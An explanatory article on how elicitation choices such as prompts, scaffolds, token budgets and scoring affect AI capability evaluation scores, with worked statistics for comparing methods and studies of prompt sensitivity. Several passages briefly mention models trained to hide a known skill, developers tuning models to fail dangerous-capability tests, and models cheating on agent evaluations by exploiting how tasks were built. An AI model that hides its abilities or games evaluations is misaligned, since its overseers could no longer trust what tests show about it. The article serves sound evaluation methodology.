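# Consistency and Elicitation Bias in AI Capability Evaluations

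## What is elicitation, and what does a capability score measure?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. The task might be to repair a bug, answer a graduate-level chemistry question or break into a computer network. AI companies, government institutes and independent testing organisations run these evaluations to compare models, track progress and judge whether a model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards.

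A capability score depends on both the model and how the testers get it to perform. Elicitation is everything the testers contribute: the wording of the prompt, the tools and software they supply, the computing power they use and any further training they give the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union, defines it as unlocking or enhancing a trained model's abilities to measure them at a level relevant to the purpose of the test. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. With effects that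 large, two competent, honest teams can test the same model and publish different scores, each with narrow error bars.

### One task, from prompt to score

In a capture-the-flag task, a standard exercise in computer security, testers set up a server with a deliberate weakness and hide a short string of text, the flag, inside it. The model has to break in and report the flag. Success is about as clear here as in any capability evaluation, but the testers still have a lot to decide.

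The evaluator first chooses a model, its settings and its host. A developer may offer the same model with safety refusals on or off and with several settings for how long it reasons before answering. Several companies may host it, and some hosts return empty or cut-off replies, according to *Why benchmarking is hard* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests. The evaluator then writes the prompt, which has to explain the goal and the form of the answer and may also tell the model to plan ahead, check its work or track its remaining budget.

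A language model on its own only produces text. To attack a server, it needs a scaffold, also called a harness, which is the software that passes the model's commands to tools, feeds the results back, manages the model's context (the text it has in view at any moment) and determines when the attempt ends. A notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, similarly describes an AI agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that equips it with tools. What the model can do also depends on which tools it has. A command line lets it run real attacks, and web access lets it read the manual for the server software and perhaps a published solution to the exercise.

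Long attempts cost money, so testers set a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write during one attempt. (A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one.) Testers have no agreed figure for this budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study of twelve models, counts input, output and reasoning tokens towards the budget. It allowed 50 million tokens per attempt on its capture-the-flag tasks and 5 million on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions for which 64,000 is typical. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities, describes budgets of 8 million tokens for one model and 16 million for another, and considers whether the scaffolds being compared needed more.

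The scorer comes last. A small program can compare the submitted string with the flag, but the testers have to decide how many guesses the model gets, whether to tell it that a guess was wrong, and how to combine repeated runs. If the model finds the flag in two runs out of five, its average success rate is 40%. It passes if one success is enough, and fails if the testers require a majority.

Published results often leave out these decisions, and developers change them between releases. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* traces how OpenAI reported its results on AIME, a mathematics competition. The company took a majority vote over 64 attempts for o1 and over 8 for o3. By GPT-5, it had apparently dropped the vote and given the model tools.

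### Four families of method

Prompting changes only the text the model receives. Testers rewrite the instructions, add worked examples or ask for step-by-step reasoning. It takes few resources, and anyone who can use the model can do it.

Scaffolding changes the software around the model. A scaffold can add tools, generate several candidate answers and pick the best, or set several copies of the model to criticise one another's work. Most of these techniques consume tokens, so it is hard to judge a scaffold separately from its token budget. For example, a scaffold built around retries will look useless if the token budget runs out after the first try.

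Fine-tuning changes the model through further training, which requires access to its weights (the numbers that training sets) or to a training service that the developer offers. A little fine-tuning can remove refusals or teach the model to use an unfamiliar tool format. There is no sharp boundary between this and heavier fine-tuning, which can teach the model the skill that the test was meant to detect. If that happens, the score no longer describes the original model.

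Internal probing examines a model's activations, the numbers that the network computes while it processes a text, rather than its answers. Researchers record the activations and train a small classifier, called a probe, to read information out of them. A probe might show that the correct answer is present inside a model that gives the wrong one. This evidence differs from a test score because somebody still has to get the model to use the information it contains. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025), which breaks activations down into recognisable concepts, does not count an active concept as competence and measures capability by benchmark scores alone.

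*LLM Capability Limits* (2026), a mostly theoretical paper, notes that different prompting, steering and fine-tuning procedures can expose different fractions of what a model can do. It describes a model's possible behaviour as a region that testers map from the inside, where each further method may push the known boundary outwards.

### Three things a score may be taken to mean

Suppose a model solves 45 of 100 tasks. The most modest reading is that this model solved 45 tasks with this prompt, scaffold and budget. That claim is indisputable if the records are accurate, but it is weak. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that researchers often claim no more than this without noticing, because a statement about a model's capability that omits the elicitation is a statement about a testing configuration.

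A company deciding whether to buy the model wants to know what a typical user would get. That user writes ordinary prompts, leaves the settings and refusals unchanged, and won't spend 50 million tokens on a question. Elicitation matters here too, but it aims to match realistic use. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that elicitation means searching for the level of capability that the evaluation question calls for, which is not always the upper limit.

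A government worried about cyberattacks wants to know what a determined, well-resourced actor could get a model to do. Such an actor might try hundreds of prompts, build a special scaffold and, if the weights are public or stolen, retrain the model. METR (2024) set this target in its elicitation guidelines, which aim to measure the capabilities that are likely to be accessible with plausible amounts of further enhancement. METR gives three reasons. People may modify the model. Even if they can't, a large number of users will find prompts and tools that no tester thought of. Outside evaluators may also suspect that the developer has tuned the model to fail the specific tasks in the test, and active elicitation makes such tuning harder.

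No test team can do all the work that a determined actor might do, so METR proposed a shortcut. Testers do some basic elicitation and then read through the remaining failures. If the model refused on ethical grounds, or a bug cut off the task instructions, the failure is "spurious", and the testers repair it or count the run as a success. If the model reasoned wrongly about a difficult technical idea, the testers try to improve its performance on practice tasks, but they count any such failure in the final test. Other failures are harder to classify because their fixes help on one kind of task and hurt on another. An agent that checks every step, for example, may run out of tokens. METR said at the time that it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way and that the categories were informed guesses. They are still useful for describing what testers estimate with this approach, which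 is the model's performance after repairs that somebody else could easily make.

An elicitation gap is the difference between the score that a given method obtains and the score that a stated, stronger level of effort would obtain. Suppose the model that solved 45 tasks would solve 30 in an ordinary chat window and 60 after a month of engineering on a large budget. The gap relative to the month of engineering is 15 tasks. A reader who takes 45 as the typical user's result overestimates that result by 15. If the score is read only as a record of what this setup obtained, there is no gap. A claim that a model has an elicitation gap can therefore be tested only if it names the level of effort used for comparison.

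METR (2026) gives a formula for the gap due to spending. Let *s*(*x*) be the score that an agent reaches with expenditure *x*, in money, tokens or time. If the testers spent *x* and the actor they have in mind would spend a larger amount *x′*, the gap is *s*(*x′*) − *s*(*x*). When the curve of *s* flattens early, the choice of *x′* hardly matters and a single number is enough, but when it keeps rising, there is no plateau to measure against and the gap grows with the budget assumed for the actor. The formula covers only spending, because a better prompt or scaffold moves the whole curve.

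A model probably doesn't have one true score. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats capability as a stable pattern of performance across structured conditions, which seems safer than treating it as a hidden number.

### The thermometer and its missing boiling point

Measurement error can be random or systematic. If you read a thermometer ten times in a bath at exactly 20 degrees, the readings will scatter a little. This is random error, and averaging reduces it. The uncertainty of the average falls with the square root of the number of readings, so four times as many readings halve it. If the factory printed the scale two degrees out of place, the readings will cluster around 18 instead. This is systematic error, and averaging more readings will not remove it, but will make the owner more confident of the wrong temperature.

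For a capability test the same split looks like this:

score = target score + elicitation bias + random error

The target score is the average score a model would get under the chosen level of elicitation. Random error comes from the particular tasks in the test and chance variation between runs, so it shrinks as testers add tasks and runs. Elicitation bias comes from the elicitation method, so adding tasks and runs doesn't reduce it.

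Published error bars usually cover only random error. For example, METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take on tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. METR (2026) calculates the error bars for this estimate, which span roughly a factor of two in each direction, by repeatedly resampling the data. Resampling cannot reveal that a better scaffold would have let the model solve tasks it failed in every run.

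Anthropic reported that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI attributed the 10-point gap, more than three times that margin, to differences in settings. It could not say which settings, because those who run benchmarks often do not publish them. The two scores alone do not show which team was closer to any particular target.

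An inaccurate thermometer can be corrected by calibration. If it reads 98 in the steam above boiling water, at an air pressure where it should read 100, you add two degrees to later readings. This method took a long time to work out. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, the host Daniel Filan retells some of the history. Calibrating a thermometer requires something that is always at the same temperature, but it is hard to confirm that without a thermometer. Early candidates included the hottest day of summer. Boiling water turned out to be unreliable too, because very pure, still water can rise well above 100 degrees before it boils, but the temperature of the steam was steadier.

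Capability testing has found no standard comparable to that steam, which would have to be a model whose full ability was known by some means other than testing. METR's guidelines suggest trying the whole procedure on a familiar model to see whether the score meets reasonable expectations, but those expectations come from earlier tests that have their own biases. Models deliberately trained to hide a known skill come closer to a standard, and METR suggests using them as an extra check. They show whether a method can recover a skill hidden in that way, but ordinary models may fall short in a different way.

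A single correction also wouldn't work for every model and task. AISI describes current elicitation methods as inconsistent and poorly transferable. McFadyen and colleagues found that telling the model whether its answers were correct helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and a software engineering benchmark, while splitting the budget over several separate attempts worked best on question-answering tests. Applying the right correction for one benchmark to another could easily make the capability estimate less accurate.

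Any correction would also go out of date, because a model's published score falls further behind what people can do with the model each time someone invents a better scaffold, even if the model itself doesn't change. In its guidelines, METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. It acknowledges that another team trying a hundred strategies might still find one within a week, and recommends checking the declaration afterwards by letting another team try to improve the result.

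### When a score is a lower bound

Because elicitation can always fall short, evaluators often call a score a lower bound on what the model can do. If a model breaks into the server and returns the flag, it has the ability to do so. If it fails, the cause may be a lack of skill, a clumsy prompt, a crashed tool or a small budget, and evaluators can't tell which from the score alone. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) states this argument mathematically. Tests of behaviour bound capability from below but give no upper bound unless the model cooperates, since a model that has an ability can behave exactly like one that lacks it.

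A capability score is a lower bound on what a determined actor could achieve. A typical user's results may be far below a score that took 50 million tokens per attempt.

A score can overstate what even a determined actor could get from a model if the model's successes aren't real. One cause is cheating, which Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the testers built it. Another is training data that contained solutions to the tasks, since the model may then recite answers while appearing to reason. METR warns against inferring recitation from a high score alone and asks for specific signs, such as long verbatim quotation from a known solution or a good result alongside evident confusion.

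Help from the testers can also inflate a score. In one condition of their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each submission was correct and allowed up to 999 submissions. This is fairly realistic for breaking into a server, since an intruder can usually tell when an attack has worked. But a researcher with an open question has no such feedback, so a score obtained with it can exceed anything a real user could reach. The same experiment had a condition without feedback, so readers can see how much difference the feedback made. Repairing failures during the test carries a related risk. METR acknowledges that its procedure may overestimate a model if testers wrongly class real failures as spurious.

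The last way to break the bound is to tune the elicitation on the tasks that produce the final score. A prompt adjusted to suit those tasks may do nothing for others. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ranks this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and holding back the rest for the final run. Picking the best of several configurations by their final scores has a similar but milder effect, because the highest score is partly due to luck. On a test of twelve tasks with one run each, a single lucky success adds about eight percentage points.

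## How can one test whether two methods agree within their error bars?

Two elicitation methods rarely give a model exactly the same score, partly because of chance. A test for agreement therefore compares the observed gap with the gap that chance alone would usually produce. The calculation is simple, but interpreting the result requires knowing which sources of random variation the error bars include.

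### What the error bars cover

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the standard methods of other experimental sciences to language model tests. He treats the tasks in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar tasks. The score then estimates what the model would get on the whole population, and the standard error measures how far such an estimate typically lands from the truth. If the model either passes or fails each task, a score *p* on *n* tasks has the standard error

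SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

A score of 60% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from 55.7% to 64.3%.

That figure includes random variation from both the choice of tasks and the runs, which Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls data noise and prediction noise. Averaging over repeated runs reduces prediction noise but not data noise. In one of Miller's examples, the chances of success on different tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Running every task twice cuts the variance of the score by a third and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against lowering the temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words) to remove prediction noise, because this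 changes the behaviour being tested and can shift the score.

Whether data noise belongs in the error bar depends on the claim being tested. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions of the same kind. Generalized accuracy has wider intervals. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The same applies to two scaffolds, since it is easier to show that one beats the other on these 500 tasks than on all potential tasks of the same kind.

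The simple formula also requires the tasks to be independent, and often they aren't. A reading test may have a dozen questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of them wrong. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which adds a term for the model's tendency to get related questions right or wrong together. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems in several languages, it raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62.

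Some evaluators use a bootstrap instead of a formula. They draw 500 tasks at random, with replacement, from the original 500, so that some tasks appear more than once and others not at all, and recompute the score. They repeat this a few thousand times and use the spread of the recomputed scores as the error bar. Miller considers this unnecessary for a plain average. It is more useful for complicated quantities such as METR's time horizons, and METR has also used it to compare scaffolds. If the tasks come in related groups, evaluators have to draw whole groups instead of individual tasks.

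*Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that error bars based on the normal distribution are usually much too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. For example, if a model solves 12 tasks out of 12, the formula above gives a standard error of zero, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would also solve all 12 about one time in twenty.

### What they leave out

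All these calculations keep the elicitation method fixed. Comparing methods requires splitting elicitation bias into two terms, so that the score of model *m* under method *s* is

score(*m*, *s*) = ability(*m*) + bias(*s*) + interaction(*m*, *s*) + sampling error

Ability here is the target score. The bias term is the amount by which a method raises or lowers every model's score. The interaction is whatever remains for a particular pairing of model and method. It can arise, for example, when a developer has trained its model on the tool format that one scaffold uses. Ordinary error bars omit both the bias and the interaction.

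Comparing methods can reveal only differences between their biases. If every method scores a model five points too low, the results look the same as if the model were five points weaker. Two scaffolds may agree perfectly and still both be wrong because they cut the model off too early.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) gives a small example of both terms. It tested three models in four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The react scaffold gave the worst result for all three models, which looks like bias. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Claude Haiku 4.5 by one task in three of the scaffolds and by three tasks in the fourth, which looks like an interaction, but a shift of two tasks out of 15 could easily be chance.

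Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) used a much larger dataset in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitting a decomposition of this kind to 22 benchmarks for AI agents. Nine of these came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 29,923 attempts by 54 models in 13 scaffolds. For each of the nine, they calculated how reliably the benchmark ranks what it tests, on a scale from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all real differences). Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models.

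More tasks would barely help, and the mathematics shows why. If σ²(M) is the variance between models, σ²(MA) is the variance of the interaction between model and scaffold, and the test uses *k* scaffolds, then reliability with infinitely many tasks approaches

σ²(M) / (σ²(M) + σ²(MA)/*k*)

The interaction term shrinks only when testers add scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues estimate that using infinitely many similar tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097 on any of the benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are imprecise because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. Their measure of how well two scaffolds agree on model rankings is 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

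Two methods can correlate highly without agreeing. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) estimates a separate ability for each model and each scaffold from results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. The model abilities correlate at 0.974 with abilities estimated from a single scaffold, Terminus 2. Some of that correlation comes from shared data, since the Terminus 2 runs make up about a third of the combinations in the full set. More importantly, a constant offset doesn't change a correlation. If one scaffold scored every model ten points lower than another did, the two sets of scores would still correlate perfectly.

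### Testing two methods

The test divides the difference between two scores by the standard error of that difference:

*z* = (score A − score B) / √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2*r* · SE(A) · SE(B))

If *z* lies outside ±1.96, sampling error alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in twenty. Here *r* is the correlation between the two methods' task-by-task results. It is zero if the methods ran on separate random samples of tasks. On shared tasks it is usually positive, because tasks that are hard in one scaffold tend to be hard in another. An unlucky draw of hard tasks then lowers both scores without changing the difference between them. Miller derives this for two models, but he intends his framework for competing prompts and settings too. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) notes that separate samples are uncommon in AI evaluation, so the term with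 *r* nearly always matters. Calculating *r* requires the results for each task, not just the two headline scores.

Suppose scaffold A solves 60% of 500 tasks and scaffold B solves 65% of the same 500. Both solve 253 of them, A alone solves 47, B alone solves 72, and neither solves the remaining 128. Only the 119 tasks that exactly one scaffold solves are evidence about which is better. If the scaffolds were equally good, each of those 119 would be a coin toss, and the difference between the number solved only by A and the number solved only by B would typically be √119, or about 11 tasks. The actual difference is 25 tasks, which gives a *z* of 2.3. Someone who ignored the pairing would calculate a standard error of 3.1 points for the 5-point gap and a *z* of 1.6, and would wrongly conclude that the gap was within the noise.

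In this example, *r* is about 0.5, so the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points, the same as for a single score. Wang found that the two standard errors are approximately equal on many tests, across a very large number of model pairs. This can serve as a rule of thumb when the results for each task are missing, but it may underestimate the standard error for pairs of scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues put an 84% probability on the choice of scaffold affecting success on individual tasks more than the choice of model does. If so, two scaffolds' results would correlate less than two models' results.

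Pairing works best when combined with repeated runs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two typical models must differ by 11 points for an unpaired test to detect the difference from one run of each model. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Declaring a difference only when the error bars don't overlap is too strict. Many readers use this check instead of doing the calculation, and *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends it. For two equally precise, independent scores, separate 95% intervals require a gap of 3.9 times the standard error of either score, while the proper test requires 2.8. Scores of 65% and 71% on 500 tasks have overlapping intervals of 60.8–69.2 and 67.0–75.0, but they differ significantly (*z* = 2.0) even without pairing.

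### Testing three or more

We now add a third scaffold, so the scores are 60%, 65% and 71%, with standard errors of 2.2, 2.1 and 2.0 points. We first assume that each scaffold ran on its own random sample of 500 tasks.

If all three scaffolds were equally good, the best estimate of their common score would be an average that gives more weight to the more precise scores (each weight is 1/SE²). Here it is 65.6%. The chi-square statistic measures how far the scores lie from that average in units of their own standard errors:

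χ² = Σ ((score − average)/SE)² = 6.6 + 0.1 + 7.0 = 13.7

If *k* methods were equal, χ² would average *k* − 1, which is 2 here. It would exceed 6.0 one time in twenty and 13.7 about one time in a thousand, so the scaffolds disagree by more than their error bars allow.

The Birge ratio is √(χ²/(*k* − 1)). It should be close to 1 when the error bars account for the scatter. Here it is 2.6, so the scores are scattered 2.6 times as widely as the error bars imply. When physicists can't explain why measurements conflict, they sometimes multiply all the error bars by this ratio. This fix is crude, but it is better than quoting error bars that are too small to account for the scatter.

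A random-effects estimate expresses the disagreement in points. The three scores have a variance of 30.3. Sampling error should contribute about 4.5 of this, the average of the squared standard errors. The remaining 25.8 is the between-method variance, and its square root is 5.1 points. A formula that weights the scores by precision also gives 5.1. Any one of the three scores, used to estimate what the model would get with a typical scaffold of this kind, therefore has a standard error of about √(25.8 + 4.5), or 5.5 points, rather than the published 2.1. Using four times as many tasks would reduce this only to 5.2.

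Three methods are too few to estimate the spread between them precisely. If scaffold effects are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the between-method standard deviation runs from about 2 to 35 points. The data are enough to establish that the spread is real, but they leave its size very uncertain.

The calculation also treats the three scaffolds as a sample from a wider population of scaffolds. In *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation*, a guide to analysing defence tests, Medlin, Haman and colleagues (2019) explain the same approach for days of testing. A system may do better on some days than others, and analysts want conclusions that hold beyond the few days they observed. But nobody picks scaffolds at random. If all three were variations on one design, analysts could infer little from the estimate about a scaffold built on a different principle.

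Usually all three scaffolds would run on the same 500 tasks. If the correlation between each pair is 0.5, the results change as follows:

| Scores compared | Gap in points | *z*, separate tasks | *z*, same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 65% | 5 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 65% and 71% | 6 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 60% and 71% | 11 | 3.7 | 5.2 |

The chi-square statistic doubles to about 27 and the Birge ratio rises to 3.7, while the between-method standard deviation rises only from 5.1 to 5.3 points. Pairing removes noise from the comparison, so there is much stronger evidence that the methods disagree, even though the estimated disagreement is barely larger. For pass-or-fail results on shared tasks, the standard version of the chi-square test is Cochran's Q, which extends the coin-toss argument to more than two methods.

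### One model for all the data

Evaluators who have many models, methods and benchmarks can fit a single statistical model to all the data instead of running dozens of separate tests. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes AISI's software for doing this. The software represents the log-odds of success as a sum of effects, such as those of the model, the benchmark and the task's difficulty, and it can include an effect for the scaffold. The effects are arranged in a hierarchy, with questions grouped into topics and topics into benchmarks. When a group has little data, the software pulls its estimate towards the average of similar groups, so an unusual result on a few tasks has less influence.

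In one example, they tested whether letting a model reason for longer improves its score on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants. They fitted statistical models with and without an effect for reasoning effort and estimated how well each would predict new data. The one with the effect did better. On most tasks, the AI models either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. A standard binomial model fits such data badly, so they switched to one that gives each task its own probability of success. Because the results on those tasks are so consistent, repeating runs on them adds little information.

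Keller and colleagues recommend a closely related technique, generalized linear mixed models, and tried it on 22 language models and three benchmarks. It gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did, but required more assumptions. The technique also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, NIST describes two sets of problems on which the language models averaged about 83%. They answered each question fairly consistently on word problems about tables, but more erratically on problems about logical fallacies. Both kinds of variation belong to sampling error in the decomposition above. An evaluator who wants to know how much the scaffold contributes has to run several scaffolds and add a term for them to the statistical model, because variation between scaffolds can't be estimated from data collected with only one.

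How much the hierarchy helps in practice is less settled. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four ways of calculating uncertainty and found that, on an agent benchmark, hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from a bootstrap over clusters. The paper is partly meant to promote HiBayES, so an independent comparison would be useful.

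### "No significant difference" is not agreement

Suppose a fourth scaffold scores 66% on the 500 shared tasks, against 65% for scaffold B. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 2.1 points and *z* is 0.5. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −3.2 to +5.2 points, so the new scaffold might be five points better, and the small *z* is not enough to show that the two methods agree.

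This mistake is easy to make with a small test. Miller calculates the smallest difference that a paired test on 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, would detect 80% of the time. Under his assumptions, it is 13.2 points if each model answers each question once, and 7.5 points if each model answers each question ten times. With one answer per question, the test would often miss a real gap of ten points.

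To show that two methods agree, testers need an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, they choose a margin, the largest gap that would make no difference to the decision at hand. If the margin is 3 points, the test starts by assuming that the methods differ by at least that much. To reject that assumption, testers must show that the difference is both above −3 and below +3. In practice, they check whether the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between those limits. (It is 90% rather than 95% because each direction gets its own 5% test.) For scores of 65% and 66%, the interval is −2.5 to +4.5, so the scaffolds fail the test. They would pass with a margin of 5 points.

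Showing that two methods agree takes a lot of data. Even if the two scaffolds were exactly equal, testers would need about 2,150 tasks for an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test with a 3-point margin. With enough data, two methods can also have a statistically significant difference and still be equivalent. If the 1-point gap persisted over 20,000 tasks, *z* would be 3.0, but the interval would lie well within the margin.

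HiBayES (Luettgau et al.) compares two results by their 95% intervals, but its test for equivalence doesn't work. It calls the results different if the intervals don't overlap, inconclusive if they overlap partly, and equivalent if the narrower interval lies completely inside the wider one. It sets no margin, meaning the largest difference that would still count as agreement. Suppose one method scores 50% over 10,000 tasks, with an interval of 49–51%, and another solves 6 tasks out of 12, with an interval of roughly 25–75%. The rule would call them equivalent, although the second method's true score could be 30% or 70%. Testers can therefore get a finding of equivalence more easily by collecting less data. A Bayesian analysis can avoid this by calculating the probability that the difference lies within a stated margin.

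### The gap between best and worst

Testers who have tried several methods may summarise the disagreement as the best score minus the worst. This gap is positive even when the methods are equally good, because random error spreads their scores. If the errors are independent, the expected gap between equally good methods is 1.7 standard errors for three methods, 2.1 for four and 3.1 for ten. In the example with three scaffolds, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 3.6 points if each scaffold were tested on a separate sample of tasks.

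Putting a bootstrap interval around the gap between the best and worst methods doesn't solve the problem. If the analyst picks the best and worst methods again in each resample, the gap can never be negative, so the interval will exclude zero almost regardless of the data. If the analyst keeps the two methods that scored best and worst in the original data, the gap can be negative, but those two are still the most extreme pair. When three methods are equal, an ordinary two-method test on that pair gives a false positive 12% of the time instead of 5%.

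The largest effect in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* is a gap of this kind. GPT-4o's best and worst scores across the four scaffolds differed by 0.267, or four tasks out of 15. But four equally good scaffolds that each solved about half of 15 separately drawn tasks would show an average gap of 27 points between best and worst by chance alone. If they shared the same tasks and their results had a correlation of 0.5, the average gap would be about 19 points. But GPT-4o had the largest gap of the three models, and picking the largest raises the gap expected by chance. Even in the most favourable case, where the best scaffold solved everything the worst one did plus four more tasks, a coin-toss test gives a one-in-eight chance of a result at least that lopsided if the two are equally good. The effect may well be real, but 15 tasks are too few to tell.

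The test is to compare the observed gap with the gaps that equally good methods would produce by chance. If three independent methods are equally good, the gap exceeds 3.3 standard errors one time in twenty. In the example that threshold is 7 points, and the observed gap of 11 points is well above it. When the methods share their tasks, the analyst can shuffle each task's three results among the scaffolds, recompute the gap, and repeat this a few thousand times. The recomputed gaps are the ones to expect from equally good scaffolds on these tasks.

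Even a gap that passes this test is probably larger than the true gap, since the best method was partly lucky and the worst partly unlucky. Testers can correct for this by choosing the best and worst methods on half of the tasks and measuring the gap between them on the other half.

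## How much do wording, answer format and model serving change a score?

Rewording a prompt without changing the request, adding or removing a question's answer options, and switching the company that hosts a model have each changed scores by more than sampling error can explain, sometimes by tens of points. However, many of the largest changes came from scoring software and servers that weren't working properly.

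### The first measurements of prompt sensitivity

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested prompt changes that most people would consider meaningless. They wrote a grammar that builds a prompt layout from a label such as "Passage", the label's capitalisation, a separator such as a colon, the spacing between fields and the numbering style for lists. Testing every layout on every question would take too many model runs, so their algorithm, FormatSpread, tries layouts on small batches of questions and runs more batches on those that look best. It uses half of its evaluation budget to find the best layout this way and the other half to find the worst. The spread is the best accuracy minus the worst.

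Across 53 classification tasks, each tested with ten layouts, the median gap between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 points. Some of that gap is due to chance, because even ten equally good layouts would show an average gap of 3 to 5 points if each ran on 1,000 questions at about 50% accuracy. But chance can't explain the largest gap, which was 76 points for Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta.

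Layouts that worked well for one model often worked badly for another. This is mostly an interaction, as defined in the previous section, rather than a bias that all models share. Giving every model the same layout therefore doesn't make a comparison fair. In 14% of cases, switching layouts reversed a lead of at least 2 points between the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2. In three quarters of those reversals, the leads under both layouts were statistically significant.

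In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of rewording a task's instructions. They had GPT-3.5 write more than 200 paraphrases per task, removed the faulty ones by hand, and collected about 6.5 million answers from 20 models on 39 tasks. One task asks for a word without a particular letter. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in that instruction lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. For 15 of 25 tasks, they found two paraphrases that ranked more pairs of models in opposite orders than in the same order.

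They concluded that evaluators should test many prompts and choose a summary that suits their purpose. A developer who wants to show that a model is robust should report the average over paraphrases. A company that will build one fixed prompt into a product should look at the maximum. For a chatbot that has to cope with many kinds of request, they propose a combined score:

combined = maximum × (1 − (maximum − average))

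On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B-Instruct scored 74% with its best paraphrase and 17% on average across paraphrases, which gives a combined score of 32%. Chance can inflate the best score. If 240 equally good paraphrases were each tested on 100 questions at about 50% accuracy, the highest-scoring one would beat the average by 10 to 14 points. Mizrahi and colleagues advise testing the best-scoring paraphrase on new questions.

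Running hundreds of prompts is expensive. PromptEval, the method that Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimates the whole distribution of scores from a small sample. Picture a table with a row for each prompt template and a column for each question. PromptEval fills in a few cells, spread evenly over the rows and columns, and predicts the rest from

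P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − β*ⱼ*))

where θ*ᵢ* is how well template *i* works and β*ⱼ* is how hard question *j* is. Exam designers use the same formula to compare pupils who answered different questions. Averaging the real and predicted cells in each row gives an estimated score for every template. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, PromptEval could estimate the distribution over 100 templates for the price of running two of them in full.

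Polo and colleagues interpret the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th as the low end for an inexperienced user. This interpretation depends on which templates are in the pool. The 95th percentile of a hundred routine paraphrases is probably well below what an expert could achieve. The formula also gives each template a single effect across all subjects, so it fits poorly if a template raises scores in physics but lowers them in law.

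### Are newer models less sensitive?

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still describes prompt sensitivity as well documented, but the largest figures it cites come from Llama 2 models: the 76-point spread above and a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama 2 70B Chat. More recent experiments have generally found smaller effects and suggest that some of the early results came from the scoring.

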